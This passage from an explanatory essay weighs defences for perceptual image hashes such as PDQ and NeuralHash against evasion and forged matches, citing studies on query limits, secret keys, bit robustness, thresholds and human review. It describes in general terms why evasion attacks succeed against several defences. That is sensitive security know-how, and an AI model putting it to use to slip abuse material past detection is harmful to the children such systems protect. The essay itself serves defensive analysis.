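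These figures hold against attackers only if the two hashes fail on different pictures. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021) reports that changes which evade one perceptual hash are likely to evade many others, so flagging a picture when either hash matches may help little against evasion. Forged matches seem to carry over from one hash to another less reliably, which favours requiring both to match, as Apple planned. Educated Guesswork adds that the second hash must be secret as well as independent, or an attacker could make one picture that matches under both. If the second hash leaked, Apple could replace it on its servers without changing the software on anyone's phone.

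There is fairly good evidence that limiting queries makes a fingerprint harder to break. In *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021) let attackers compute as many codes as they liked, and evasion succeeded against five hand-designed hashes more than 99.9 percent of the time. When Sun and colleagues limited queries, black-box evasion of unprotected hashes succeeded only 20.6 percent of the time. The studies used different hashes and allowed different changes, so the limit can't account for the whole difference. *Assessing the Adversarial Security of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms* (2024) also reports resistance to black-box attacks, assuming a realistic limit on queries. But *Bugs in our Pockets* cites an attack that evaded server-side scanning with only limited queries.

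Secret keys work well until they leak, as the tests of SPRINT showed. Yao and Juarez note that a leaked key for one generator compromises only that generator, rather than everything, as a leaked key for the whole system would. Jain and colleagues doubt that secrecy would help hashes such as PDQ much. A developer could secretly change which features of a picture the hash uses, but attackers could still learn from the codes. The hash would also recognise fewer edited copies, because the standard features are the most informative.

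Longer codes can separate unrelated pictures better, which would let a system tolerate more differing bits, but they also reveal more about the pictures. *Assessing the Adversarial Security of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms* reports that attackers can reconstruct pictures from their codes, although a revised version found the three hashes it tested fairly resistant to this.

Jiang and colleagues tried to make each bit harder to flip instead of adding more bits. PDQ measures broad patterns of light and dark in a picture and sets each bit according to whether one measurement is above the median. A few measurements are usually large and the rest lie close to the median, where a tiny change can flip the bit. RD-PHash mixes the measurements before setting the bits. For example, if two numbers are 10 and 0.2 and each bit records only a number's sign, a change of just over 0.2 flips the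 second bit. Replacing the numbers with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, gives about 7.2 and 6.9, so flipping either bit takes a much larger change.

This reduced the number of bits that attacks could flip by up to 71 percent, without retraining. But in the example, both new bits depend mostly on the 10, so they will nearly always agree. Even if each bit is perfectly balanced, the two together distinguish fewer pictures than two independent bits would. Dependence between bits was the main reason NeuralHash collided so often on portraits.

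A looser matching threshold is a poor defence against evasion. Jain and colleagues estimated how many innocent pictures WhatsApp would flag each day if it checked 4.5 billion pictures against 100,000 database entries. With PDQ, the number rose from about 1 million at a threshold of 70 bits to 1.6 billion at 90 bits, and their attack still worked at both. Adding altered copies to the database didn't look promising either. When the researchers attacked the same picture 50 times, the fingerprints of the altered copies differed from one another by about as much as the threshold, so adding one copy to the database would often fail to catch another.

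Requiring several matches before flagging a user protects people from accidental errors but does little against evasion. Jain and colleagues compared a user who sends 1,000 innocent pictures with one who sends 900 innocent pictures and 100 altered illegal ones. The system was about as likely to flag the first user as the second, because it matched the altered pictures about as rarely as the innocent ones.

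Human review is the best protection against false accusations because it doesn't depend on the fingerprint. Apple did not have the original abuse images, so its reviewers would have judged whether a flagged picture showed abuse, not whether it resembled a database entry. If someone had planted a harmless picture in the database, the reviewers would not have reported matches to it unless somebody had also told them to look for it.

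### On the user's own device

When a phone computes the fingerprint, its owner can usually find a way to compute as many as they like, so query limits fail. A secret key helps only until someone extracts it. Apple planned to hide match results from the phone, but someone with a banned picture could still have computed the fingerprints of the original and an altered copy and seen that they differed.

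Robust training still helps on a phone, because its proofs already assume that the attacker knows everything about the network. DualShield's proof also allows for such an attacker, but assumes that they can't control the noise, which a phone's owner might be able to do. The phone would also have to compute thousands of extra fingerprints for every certified decision. Human review and a second hash on a server work only if the company can see some version of the picture, which end-to-end encryption is meant to prevent.

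A developer can also limit the consequences of a match on the device. In 2021, Apple announced a separate tool that would look for sexually explicit pictures in messages on children's accounts. The phone would warn the child before showing or sending one. If a child under 13 went ahead, the phone could also notify the parents, and it would keep the picture for them to see. Nothing would go to Apple or the police. A forged match could therefore cause a needless warning or an awkward conversation, but not a criminal report.
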